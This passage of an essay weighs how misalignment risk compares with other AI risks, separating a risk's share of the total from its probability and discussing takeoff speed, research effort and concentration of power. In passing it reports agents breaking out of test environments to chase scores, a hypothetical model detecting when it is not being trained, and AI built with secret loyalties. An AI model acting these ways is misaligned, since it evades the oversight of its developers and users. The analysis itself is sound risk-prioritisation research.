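Lowering the probability of misalignment doesn't necessarily change its rank among AI risks. In the earlier scenario where engineers cut misalignment risk from 20 to 8 percent and the other sources together stay at 5 percent, misalignment is still the largest risk. Shah's estimate of about 10 percent can't be used to rank misalignment without estimates of the other risks.

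Five podcast guests compare AI takeover with dangers such as climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI-enabled conflict. They consider these "near-certain or more credible" and a takeover speculative, and conclude that "Concern, planning, and resources should be allocated to those other threats first." This compares different kinds of event. It is nearly certain that the climate is changing, but much less certain that this will cause human extinction, the outcome people usually have in mind when they worry about a takeover. Ranking the threats by extinction risk requires estimating the probability that each causes extinction, and ranking them by expected deaths requires counting smaller disasters too. What to fund first also depends on what the money can achieve.

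A risk's rank also depends on how finely people divide the list. In the 2020 survey, the median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50 percent, but each scenario alone had about the same median as war or misuse, so Astral Codex Ten declared the winner to be "Nobody in particular!" If the survey had offered a single option for misalignment, it would probably have had a clear winner, even with respondents holding the same views.

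### A comment that keeps the effects apart

A commenter in an online discussion of short timelines and slow takeoffs avoided most of these mistakes. The comment lists two effects of slower takeoffs, "decreased accident risk because of iteration to solve technical problem" and more competitive and economic pressure to deploy an unsafe model. "Accident" here means that developers haven't solved the technical problem of making AI safe, which is close to what this report calls misalignment. The comment separately lists the effects of shorter timelines, including more accident risk, less misuse and slower takeoffs.

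The commenter only then judges, tentatively, that a late, fast takeoff is the safest overall, because they think the unsolved technical problem and the pressure to deploy make up most of the risk. Someone who worries more about misuse can accept the same list and reach a different conclusion.

Another participant noticed that one effect was missing. A slower takeoff might produce warning shots, which could improve governance and reduce the pressure to rush. The first commenter agreed that this effect exists but didn't expect it to outweigh the extra time for competition, though they weren't confident about that. The other participant also objected to the phrase "slowing takeoff", because slowing down just before the dangerous stage seems much more valuable than slowing down earlier. Neither gave any numbers, so the exchange doesn't settle whether a slow takeoff lowers misalignment risk.

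### Questions for testing an argument

The July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* is useful to test because it makes claims about both shares and probabilities and usually distinguishes between them.

- **What does the probability assume?** The essay is clear about this. The words "conditioned on AGI turning out badly" introduce the guess that the cause would be a "hot mess", so the guess is about shares. A reader who repeats it as "a hot mess is the most likely future" has dropped the condition.

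- **What is the total?** The author thinks that "more likely than not" things will go well, which puts the chance of a very bad outcome below 50 percent but doesn't narrow it further. The total also covers more than extinction, since it includes a slide into authoritarian rule in the United States. We therefore can't compare the essay's shares directly with those in the 2020 survey, where respondents assumed an existential catastrophe.

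- **Which dangers does each category include?** The essay says openly that its categories overlap, and describes the "hot mess" as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above". In its example, misaligned systems inside a lab act in the outside world without permission, which reveals how powerful they are and feeds the fear that leads to war. If the outcome falls into the "hot mess" category, misalignment may still have helped to cause it.

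- **Does the argument stop once it has rejected the sudden version?** It doesn't. The author finds a story in which one AI suddenly escapes less realistic than *AI 2027*, where each generation of AI helps to build the next and becomes less trustworthy. The essay then judges this gradual story separately, calls it "less likely" in light of what researchers have learned in recent years, and says that it can't yet be ruled out.

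- **Less likely than what?** This is where the essay is least clear. "Less likely" could mean less likely than the author used to think, or less likely than the other scenarios. The evidence concerns misalignment itself, namely how today's models fail, so it supports a lower probability whatever happens to the other risks. But the author gives no figure, so we can't tell how much lower.

- **Does a lower probability turn into a lower rank?** The author doesn't make that step. Although the essay expects a "hot mess" to be the most likely bad outcome, the first thing it recommends is better technical safety and alignment, because trustworthy AI would help in the other scenarios too.

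- **Does the argument compare slow takeoffs with fast ones?** The essay has no such comparison. It treats the misalignment of AI that builds its successors as a quantity that changes continuously, and expects it to grow or shrink, since an exact balance would be a coincidence. The author is optimistic that developers can make it shrink as AI improves but says this "remains to be seen". Whether it shrinks could depend on how much time developers have. The author touches on this when discussing a pause in AI development, and finds the most compelling reason for one to be that safety research could catch up with capabilities. But the essay doesn't estimate how much the extra time would lower misalignment risk. The reasons it gives for thinking a gradual takeover less likely concern how current models behave, so they are not evidence that slowing a takeoff down would make misalignment less likely.

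## What the confusion does to priorities among AI risks

To choose which AI risk to work on, we need to know how much one more unit of work, such as a researcher's year, would lower the total probability of catastrophe. This is the work's marginal risk reduction. If we ignore for now how the risks interact, the figure for misalignment is

$$f_m \times p_m = f_m \times \text{share} \times \text{total risk}$$

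where $f_m$ is the fraction of misalignment risk that one unit of work removes. Misalignment's share is only one of the three factors on the right.

Misalignment could make up 50 percent of total AI risk whether that total is low or high. In one hypothetical world, misalignment has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and so do the other AI sources combined. In another, both figures are 20 percent. If a unit of work removes a tenth of misalignment risk, it lowers that risk by 0.5 percentage points in the first world and 2 in the second.

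Suppose a misalignment researcher estimated the risk from misalignment at 20 percent and from other AI sources at 5 percent. She then becomes convinced that a slow takeoff cuts misalignment's share of the total from 80 to 50 percent. If the share fell because misalignment risk dropped to 5 percent, her work is worth a quarter of what it was. If it fell because the other risks rose to 20 percent, her work is worth nearly as much as before. She can't decide whether to change fields until she knows which risk changed.

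### When the share is enough

Each source's share of total AI risk is enough to decide how to split a fixed AI budget if equal effort removes an equal fraction of the risk from every source. Total risk and the fraction removed are then the same for each source, so only the shares affect the comparison. If misalignment's share is twice that of war, the first unit of work on misalignment reduces risk twice as much as the first unit on war.

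The shares also determine where later units should go. Suppose misalignment is 80 percent of total risk and each unit removes a tenth of whatever risk remains in its source. Roughly the first 13 units should go to misalignment, which brings it level with all other risks combined, and the rest should be split equally between the two. This allocation is the same whether the risks start at 16 and 4 percent or at 4 and 1 percent.

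Toby Ord proposes a simpler rule, the Principle of Proportionality, in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. If several risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to how much each adds to the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice*, a forum post by four readers, objects that Ord doesn't justify the principle. Ord credits it to Owen Cotton-Barratt, and the post traces it to an article that states it only as a conjecture.

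The rule does follow from one common assumption about returns, which is that each doubling of effort on a source removes the same fraction of its original risk. If $x_i$ is the effort already spent on source $i$ and $p_i$ is its risk, the value of the next unit is then proportional to

$$\frac{p_i}{x_i}$$

The best split makes this ratio equal for every source, so effort has to be proportional to risk.

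The readers' stronger objection is that the risks don't look equally tractable. Scientists understand biological risks fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas researchers disagree about how a misalignment catastrophe would unfold. The post argues that this uncertainty should lower our estimate of how tractable misalignment is. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lower estimate, since the problem could also turn out to be easier than expected, but it is a good reason not to assume that the risks are equally tractable.

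Ord's rule also describes how the whole world should spend, and he says individuals should help bring its spending into line with the rule. Suppose misalignment deserves 80 percent of the spending but already gets 95 percent. A donor who accepts both figures should give everything to work on the other sources of risk, although the risk from misalignment is four times as large as the others combined.

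### When it is not enough

Misalignment's share of AI risk is not enough to decide whether to work on AI at all. Suppose a donor could instead fund work on natural pandemics that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 point per unit. If each AI source is at 5 percent, the pandemic work is better, because misalignment work lowers the chance by only 0.5 points per unit. If each is at 20 percent, misalignment work lowers it by 2 points per unit, twice as much as the pandemic work.

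Misalignment's share of total AI risk doesn't determine how much to spend on AI safety. Suppose a government will pay for safety work as long as each unit removes at least 0.5 percentage points of risk, and each unit removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The government should buy one unit of misalignment work if misalignment risk is 5 percent and 14 units if it is 20 percent, even though misalignment gets half of the money in both cases.

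Confusing misalignment risk with its share of total AI risk is probably most harmful when someone is deciding whether to push for a slower takeoff. Suppose a treaty would slow takeoff and cut misalignment's share from 80 to 50 percent. If it lowered misalignment risk from 20 to 5 percent while the other risks stayed at 5, total risk would fall from 25 to 10 percent. If it left misalignment risk at 20 percent and raised the others to 20, total risk would rise to 40 percent. Supporters and opponents of the treaty could therefore cite the same change in share.

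Priorities also depend on how many people already work on each risk. If misalignment is a 20 percent risk with a hundred people working on it, and war is a 5 percent risk with ten, there are 0.2 percentage points of risk per person for misalignment and 0.5 for war. With the same returns to effort, the next person does two and a half times as much good by working on war than on misalignment.

### How the other dangers change the value of the work

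Saving the world from misalignment is worth less if something else destroys it anyway. When the risks are independent, total risk is

$$1 - (1 - p_m)(1 - p_o)$$

so cutting misalignment risk by one point lowers the total by only $1 - p_o$ points. If the other risks are at 5 percent, that is 0.95 points, and if they are at 20 percent, it is 0.8. The rise from 5 to 20 percent therefore makes misalignment work 16 percent less valuable. With misalignment at 20 percent, the same rise cuts its share from 80 to 50, which is a fall of more than a third. Someone who used the share as a guide would reduce their effort far too much.

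The correction also narrows the initial gap between the two worlds. If the risks are independent, a unit of misalignment work lowers total risk by 0.475 points in the first world and 1.6 in the second. It therefore does 3.4 times as much good in the second world, compared with four times in the simpler calculation.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how best to divide a budget among independent risks. Humanity has to survive all of them, so the aim is to maximise the product of its chances of surviving each one. The best split depends on humanity's chance of surviving each risk divided by that risk's addressability, which is how much the chance rises per dollar. Risks with a lower ratio should get more money. If humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one threat and a 40 percent chance of surviving another, raising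 the first chance to 9 percent gives an overall chance of 3.6 percent, while raising the second to 80 percent gives 3.2 percent.

The effect is smaller at less extreme odds. If the chance of surviving misalignment is 80 percent and the chance of surviving everything else is 95 percent, a dollar spent on the other risks would have to remove about 19 percent more percentage points of risk than a dollar spent on misalignment to do as much good. If the chances were 90 and 99 percent, it would have to remove 10 percent more.

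Elga and colleagues also tested whether people see this. They asked 2,072 Americans who had passed an attention check to divide an imaginary $100 million among three disasters. On average, they spread the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to disasters that responded well to money, but not enough to those that humanity was least likely to survive. In one version of the task, participants saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of surviving each disaster, which is nearly the answer, but they did no better.

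The participants were members of the public, not officials or donors, and the task unrealistically assumed that each extra dollar spent on a risk reduces that risk as much as the last. The paper's practical suggestion doesn't depend on that assumption. It recommends showing decision-makers whole budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total risk. They could then choose between budgets without comparing projects one at a time, and a risk's share of the total couldn't mislead them.

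AI risks are probably not independent. Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of existential risks, and he recommends checking whether a conclusion holds if the risks are independent, perfectly correlated or anticorrelated. The table shows these three cases for work that lowers misalignment risk by one percentage point, starting from 20 percent. The last row assumes that the work helps first in futures where no other catastrophe would have happened.

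| How the risks relate | Total saved if other risks are 5% | Total saved if other risks are 20% |
|---|---|---|
| They never occur in the same future | 1 point | 1 point |
| They are independent | 0.95 points | 0.8 points |
| They overlap as much as possible | 1 point | 0 points |

In the extreme case, solving misalignment alone saves nothing, because every future in which misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe is also one in which something else would. This might be roughly true if one cause, such as a reckless race between states, lay behind both dangers. Work on that cause would then be worth more than work on either danger, and misalignment work would regain its value once somebody had dealt with the other risks.

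According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of his AI Impacts interview, Christiano argued that there can't be many things that each reduce the expected value of the future by 10 percent, because otherwise no value would be left. We should therefore start out doubting that any particular thing, including AI, is that bad.

Read literally, this is too strong. A commenter on the newsletter pointed this out with the example of death stars that threaten the Earth one after another. If each destroys 90 percent of the remaining value, the future's value falls from 100 to 10 to 1 without ever reaching zero. Ten independent risks of 10 percent each would leave about 35 percent of the future's value. Still, there must be thousands of things people could worry about, and at most a few dozen can be this bad if much of the future's value is to survive, so it is reasonable to start with doubt.

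Another commenter imagined that AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would each be certain to end civilisation if nobody worked on them. Fixing one or two would then achieve nothing, but fixing all three would be enormously valuable. The commenter concluded that Christiano's remark is a reason to make sure other people fix the other problems, and doesn't show that AI safety work is less valuable in any simple sense.

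Christiano thought that concerted effort could halve the 10 percent loss from AI. If AI were the only risk, this would raise the chance of survival by 5 points, from 90 to 95 percent. If there were nine other independent risks of the same size, it would raise it by only about 2 points, from 35 to 37 percent. In both cases, the relative increase is 5.6 percent. Other dangers reduce the absolute benefit of work on any AI risk in the same way, so the overall level of danger is a poor reason to switch from one AI risk to another.

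### Who will do the work anyway

The value of extra safety work also depends on how much other people will do, and takeoff speed affects that. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to push for a slow takeoff where they can, because it is probably much safer. But they advise technical researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs, because far less safety work will be done in those cases and each extra piece will count for more.

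The earlier example, with a 20 percent risk in a fast takeoff, 6 percent in a slow one and a 70 percent chance that takeoff is slow, shows how strong the second argument can be. Suppose that safety researchers will do 10 units of work in total if takeoff is fast and 1,000 if it is slow, in line with the guess that slowness could bring hundreds of times as much work. With Ord's rule for returns, we multiply the chance of each takeoff by its risk and divide by the effort:

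$$\frac{0.3 \times 20}{10} = 0.6 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.7 \times 6}{1000} = 0.0042$$

In this example, a unit of work aimed at fast takeoffs is about 140 times as valuable as one aimed at slow takeoffs, and nearly all of that comes from the difference in effort. Fast takeoffs account for 59 percent of the misalignment risk, which by itself would justify only a slight preference for working on them.

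The calculation relies on at least two questionable assumptions. It counts a unit of work done now the same as one done later, but early researchers can found a field, train people and rule out dead ends. Early work on slow takeoffs would match work on fast ones if each unit were worth about 140 later units, which is a lot but perhaps not absurd for the best work. The calculation also assumes that nobody does much research during a fast takeoff, but Shah now expects AI to speed up alignment research about as much as other AI research. If AI raised the total research in a fast takeoff from 10 units to 500, the advantage of working on fast takeoffs would shrink from 140 times to about 3.

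Researchers also can't do useful work on fast takeoffs unless they can guess what the systems will look like. Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge that today's safety work may not apply to the AI that arrives. In a slow takeoff researchers can start again with better information, but in a fast one they have to rely on whatever they had prepared, which makes good preparation both more valuable and harder to do.

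Cotton-Barratt and Ord add a warning about their own advice. Safety researchers pay a lot of attention to AI that improves itself, since that is the most likely route to a fast takeoff, but if they advertise how powerful the method is, other people may build such systems and make the takeoff faster. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also think it is a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing a broader strategy, because the strategy may affect which takeoff happens. With the same numbers, a policy that raises the chance of a slow takeoff from 70 to 71 percent lowers overall misalignment risk by 0.14 points. If slow takeoffs also add 5 points to the other AI risks, the net gain is 0.09 points, which someone who looked only at fast takeoffs would miss entirely.

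In 2022, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that in a slow takeoff, many parts of the alignment problem will first appear in systems too weak to pose an existential risk, and companies will do a lot of work on them for commercial reasons. He concluded that people who care mainly about existential risk should try to predict which parts industry will neglect and work on those.

On this view, outside work counts only for the risk reduction it adds. If companies would cut misalignment risk from 20 to 8 percent on their own, an outside researcher who duplicates their work adds nothing to that 12-point reduction. The remaining 8 percent may be harder to reduce, but it is where an outsider can help.

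One reply to Shlegeris distinguishes two kinds of slow takeoff, one in which AI systems start acting as agents early and one in which they start late. In the early case, a language model might prefer writing romance to anything else and try to detect when it isn't in training so it can steer its answers toward romance. Ordinary retraining would only replace this quirk with another. The company would work hard on the problem, because it is embarrassing and means throwing away a fifth of the model's output. In the late case, models take over a growing share of the economy without acting much like agents until just before the end. Companies would fix cheating on tasks and failures to follow instructions, but might learn little about systems with aims of their own. Someone outside the companies should then choose much the same projects as in a fast takeoff.

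The events of 2026 look more like the early case. Agents broke out of test environments, the failures were public and embarrassing, and OpenAI paused training and changed how it grades its models. That supports Shlegeris. But those agents were apparently chasing a good score on their task. Companies have a strong motive to stop this because it annoys customers and leads to lawsuits. They have a weaker motive to look for a hidden long-term aim that does no damage yet, so industry probably won't do enough of that work by default.

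Neither argument shows that a misalignment catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who expects industry to do most of the ordinary alignment work has a reason to choose a different project, perhaps within the same field. They have a reason to work on another risk only if the neglected parts of misalignment are smaller or harder to reduce than those of the other risk.

### Moving effort to concentration of power

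In 2025 and 2026 longtermists argued about whether to move effort from misalignment to the danger that a small group uses AI to take control. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways this could happen besides AI taking over the work of soldiers and officials. For example, a company could build secret loyalties into its AI systems, so that they seem to serve a government or army but work for the company's leaders. Those systems could then pass the loyalty on to the AI they help build.

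Some reasons for the shift in priorities raise another risk's share of the total without raising its probability. Many longtermists now think alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, partly because language models understand what people want. Suppose this lowers misalignment risk from 20 to 8 percent while the risk from concentration of power stays at 4 percent. If these are the only two risks, concentration's share doubles from 17 to 33 percent, but its probability hasn't changed. If the risks are independent, work that removes a tenth of the concentration risk becomes 15 percent more valuable, because a world that avoids dictatorship is now less likely to be lost to misaligned AI. So good news about alignment is a strong reason to do less work on misalignment, but only a weak reason to value work on concentration more highly than before.

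Assumptions about alignment can also slip into the estimates. A forum post also called *Extreme power concentration* maps the routes to that outcome and explicitly assumes that AI systems do roughly what their operators want. A probability estimated on that assumption needs to be multiplied by the chance that the assumption is true. If concentration of power is 10 percent likely given that alignment succeeds, and alignment has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, the overall probability is 8 percent plus the chance that alignment fails and power is concentrated anyway.

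Other reasons concern the absolute risk of concentration of power. One is takeoff speed. If AI went from useless to superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to plan how to seize control of it, while over many decades governments could adapt. At a speed in between, a few well-placed people may see what is coming and prepare before institutions catch up. Concentration of power is therefore most likely at moderate speeds, and a slower takeoff could raise or lower the risk, depending on how fast it would otherwise have been. Another reason is that some longtermists think the US government has become less respectful of the separation of powers and unusually hostile to AI safety laws. If they are right, concentration of power is more likely than they used to think, whether or not misalignment risk has changed.

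Priorities depend on how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. People who focus on extinction tend to put misalignment first, because human tyrants usually want other people to be alive. One participant in the debate replied that most AI takeovers probably wouldn't kill everyone, since a superintelligent system would need almost no resources to keep some humans alive. That participant saw both dangers as being about who controls the future. Others disagreed that some humans would probably survive, and thought extinction was the most likely result of losing control. Someone who thinks a misaligned takeover is five times as bad as a human one should multiply its probability by five before comparing the two.

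The strongest argument for prioritising concentration of power is that it is neglected. *Extreme power concentration* counts a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working on the AI version of the problem. As of September 2025, it reports only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, although more money was available privately. A participant in the debate guessed that longtermists put ten to a hundred times as much money and labour into AI safety. If the true figure is thirty and returns follow Ord's rule, the next person does as much good working on concentration of power as on misalignment even if concentration is only a thirtieth as likely. If the probability of concentration is 4 percent and that of misalignment is 8 percent, the next person does 15 times as much good working on concentration.

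I would not trust that multiple.

That multiple is probably much too high. Ord's rule treats the first efforts on a problem as the most productive, but in a field this young nobody yet knows which efforts help, and some could do harm. *Extreme power concentration* warns that publicising the routes to power might give people ideas or set off a scramble, and that tighter government oversight of AI companies might help officials seize control themselves. A commenter elsewhere bet that most efforts to spread power more widely would do net harm by putting dangerous technology in more hands. The problem also looks less neglected if we count the courts, legislators and academics who work against concentrated power in general. *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but advises most people to keep it in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

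Some projects reduce both misalignment risk and the risk of power concentration. An alignment audit, which checks whether a system has hidden objectives, could reveal a secret loyalty to a company's leaders as well as an aim that nobody intended. With misalignment risk at 8 percent and concentration risk at 4 percent, an audit programme that removed 8 percent of each would lower their total by 0.96 percentage points. A project that removed a tenth of misalignment risk only would lower it by 0.8 points. Other projects reduce one risk but increase the other. A single developer without competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety, and fewer people would have access to dangerous systems. But the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless, and *Extreme power concentration* says it is unclear which effect is larger.

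*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* treats human and AI takeover as ends of a messy spectrum and doubts that drawing a sharp line between them is useful. If executives rely on AI advisers that quietly favour the company, it may be impossible to tell whether the executives or the AIs are in charge. Classifying such a case as human or AI takeover would change misalignment's share of total risk, but not how much auditing the advisers would lower that total.

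In a small survey at a summit on existential security, 16 people ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first among nine priorities and misaligned power-seeking AI second. The participant who ran the survey warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. Respondents were choosing where to put one highly capable person who could work on anything, so their ranking was about marginal risk reduction. Someone who thought misalignment several times as likely as concentration of power to cause a catastrophe could have given the same ranking.
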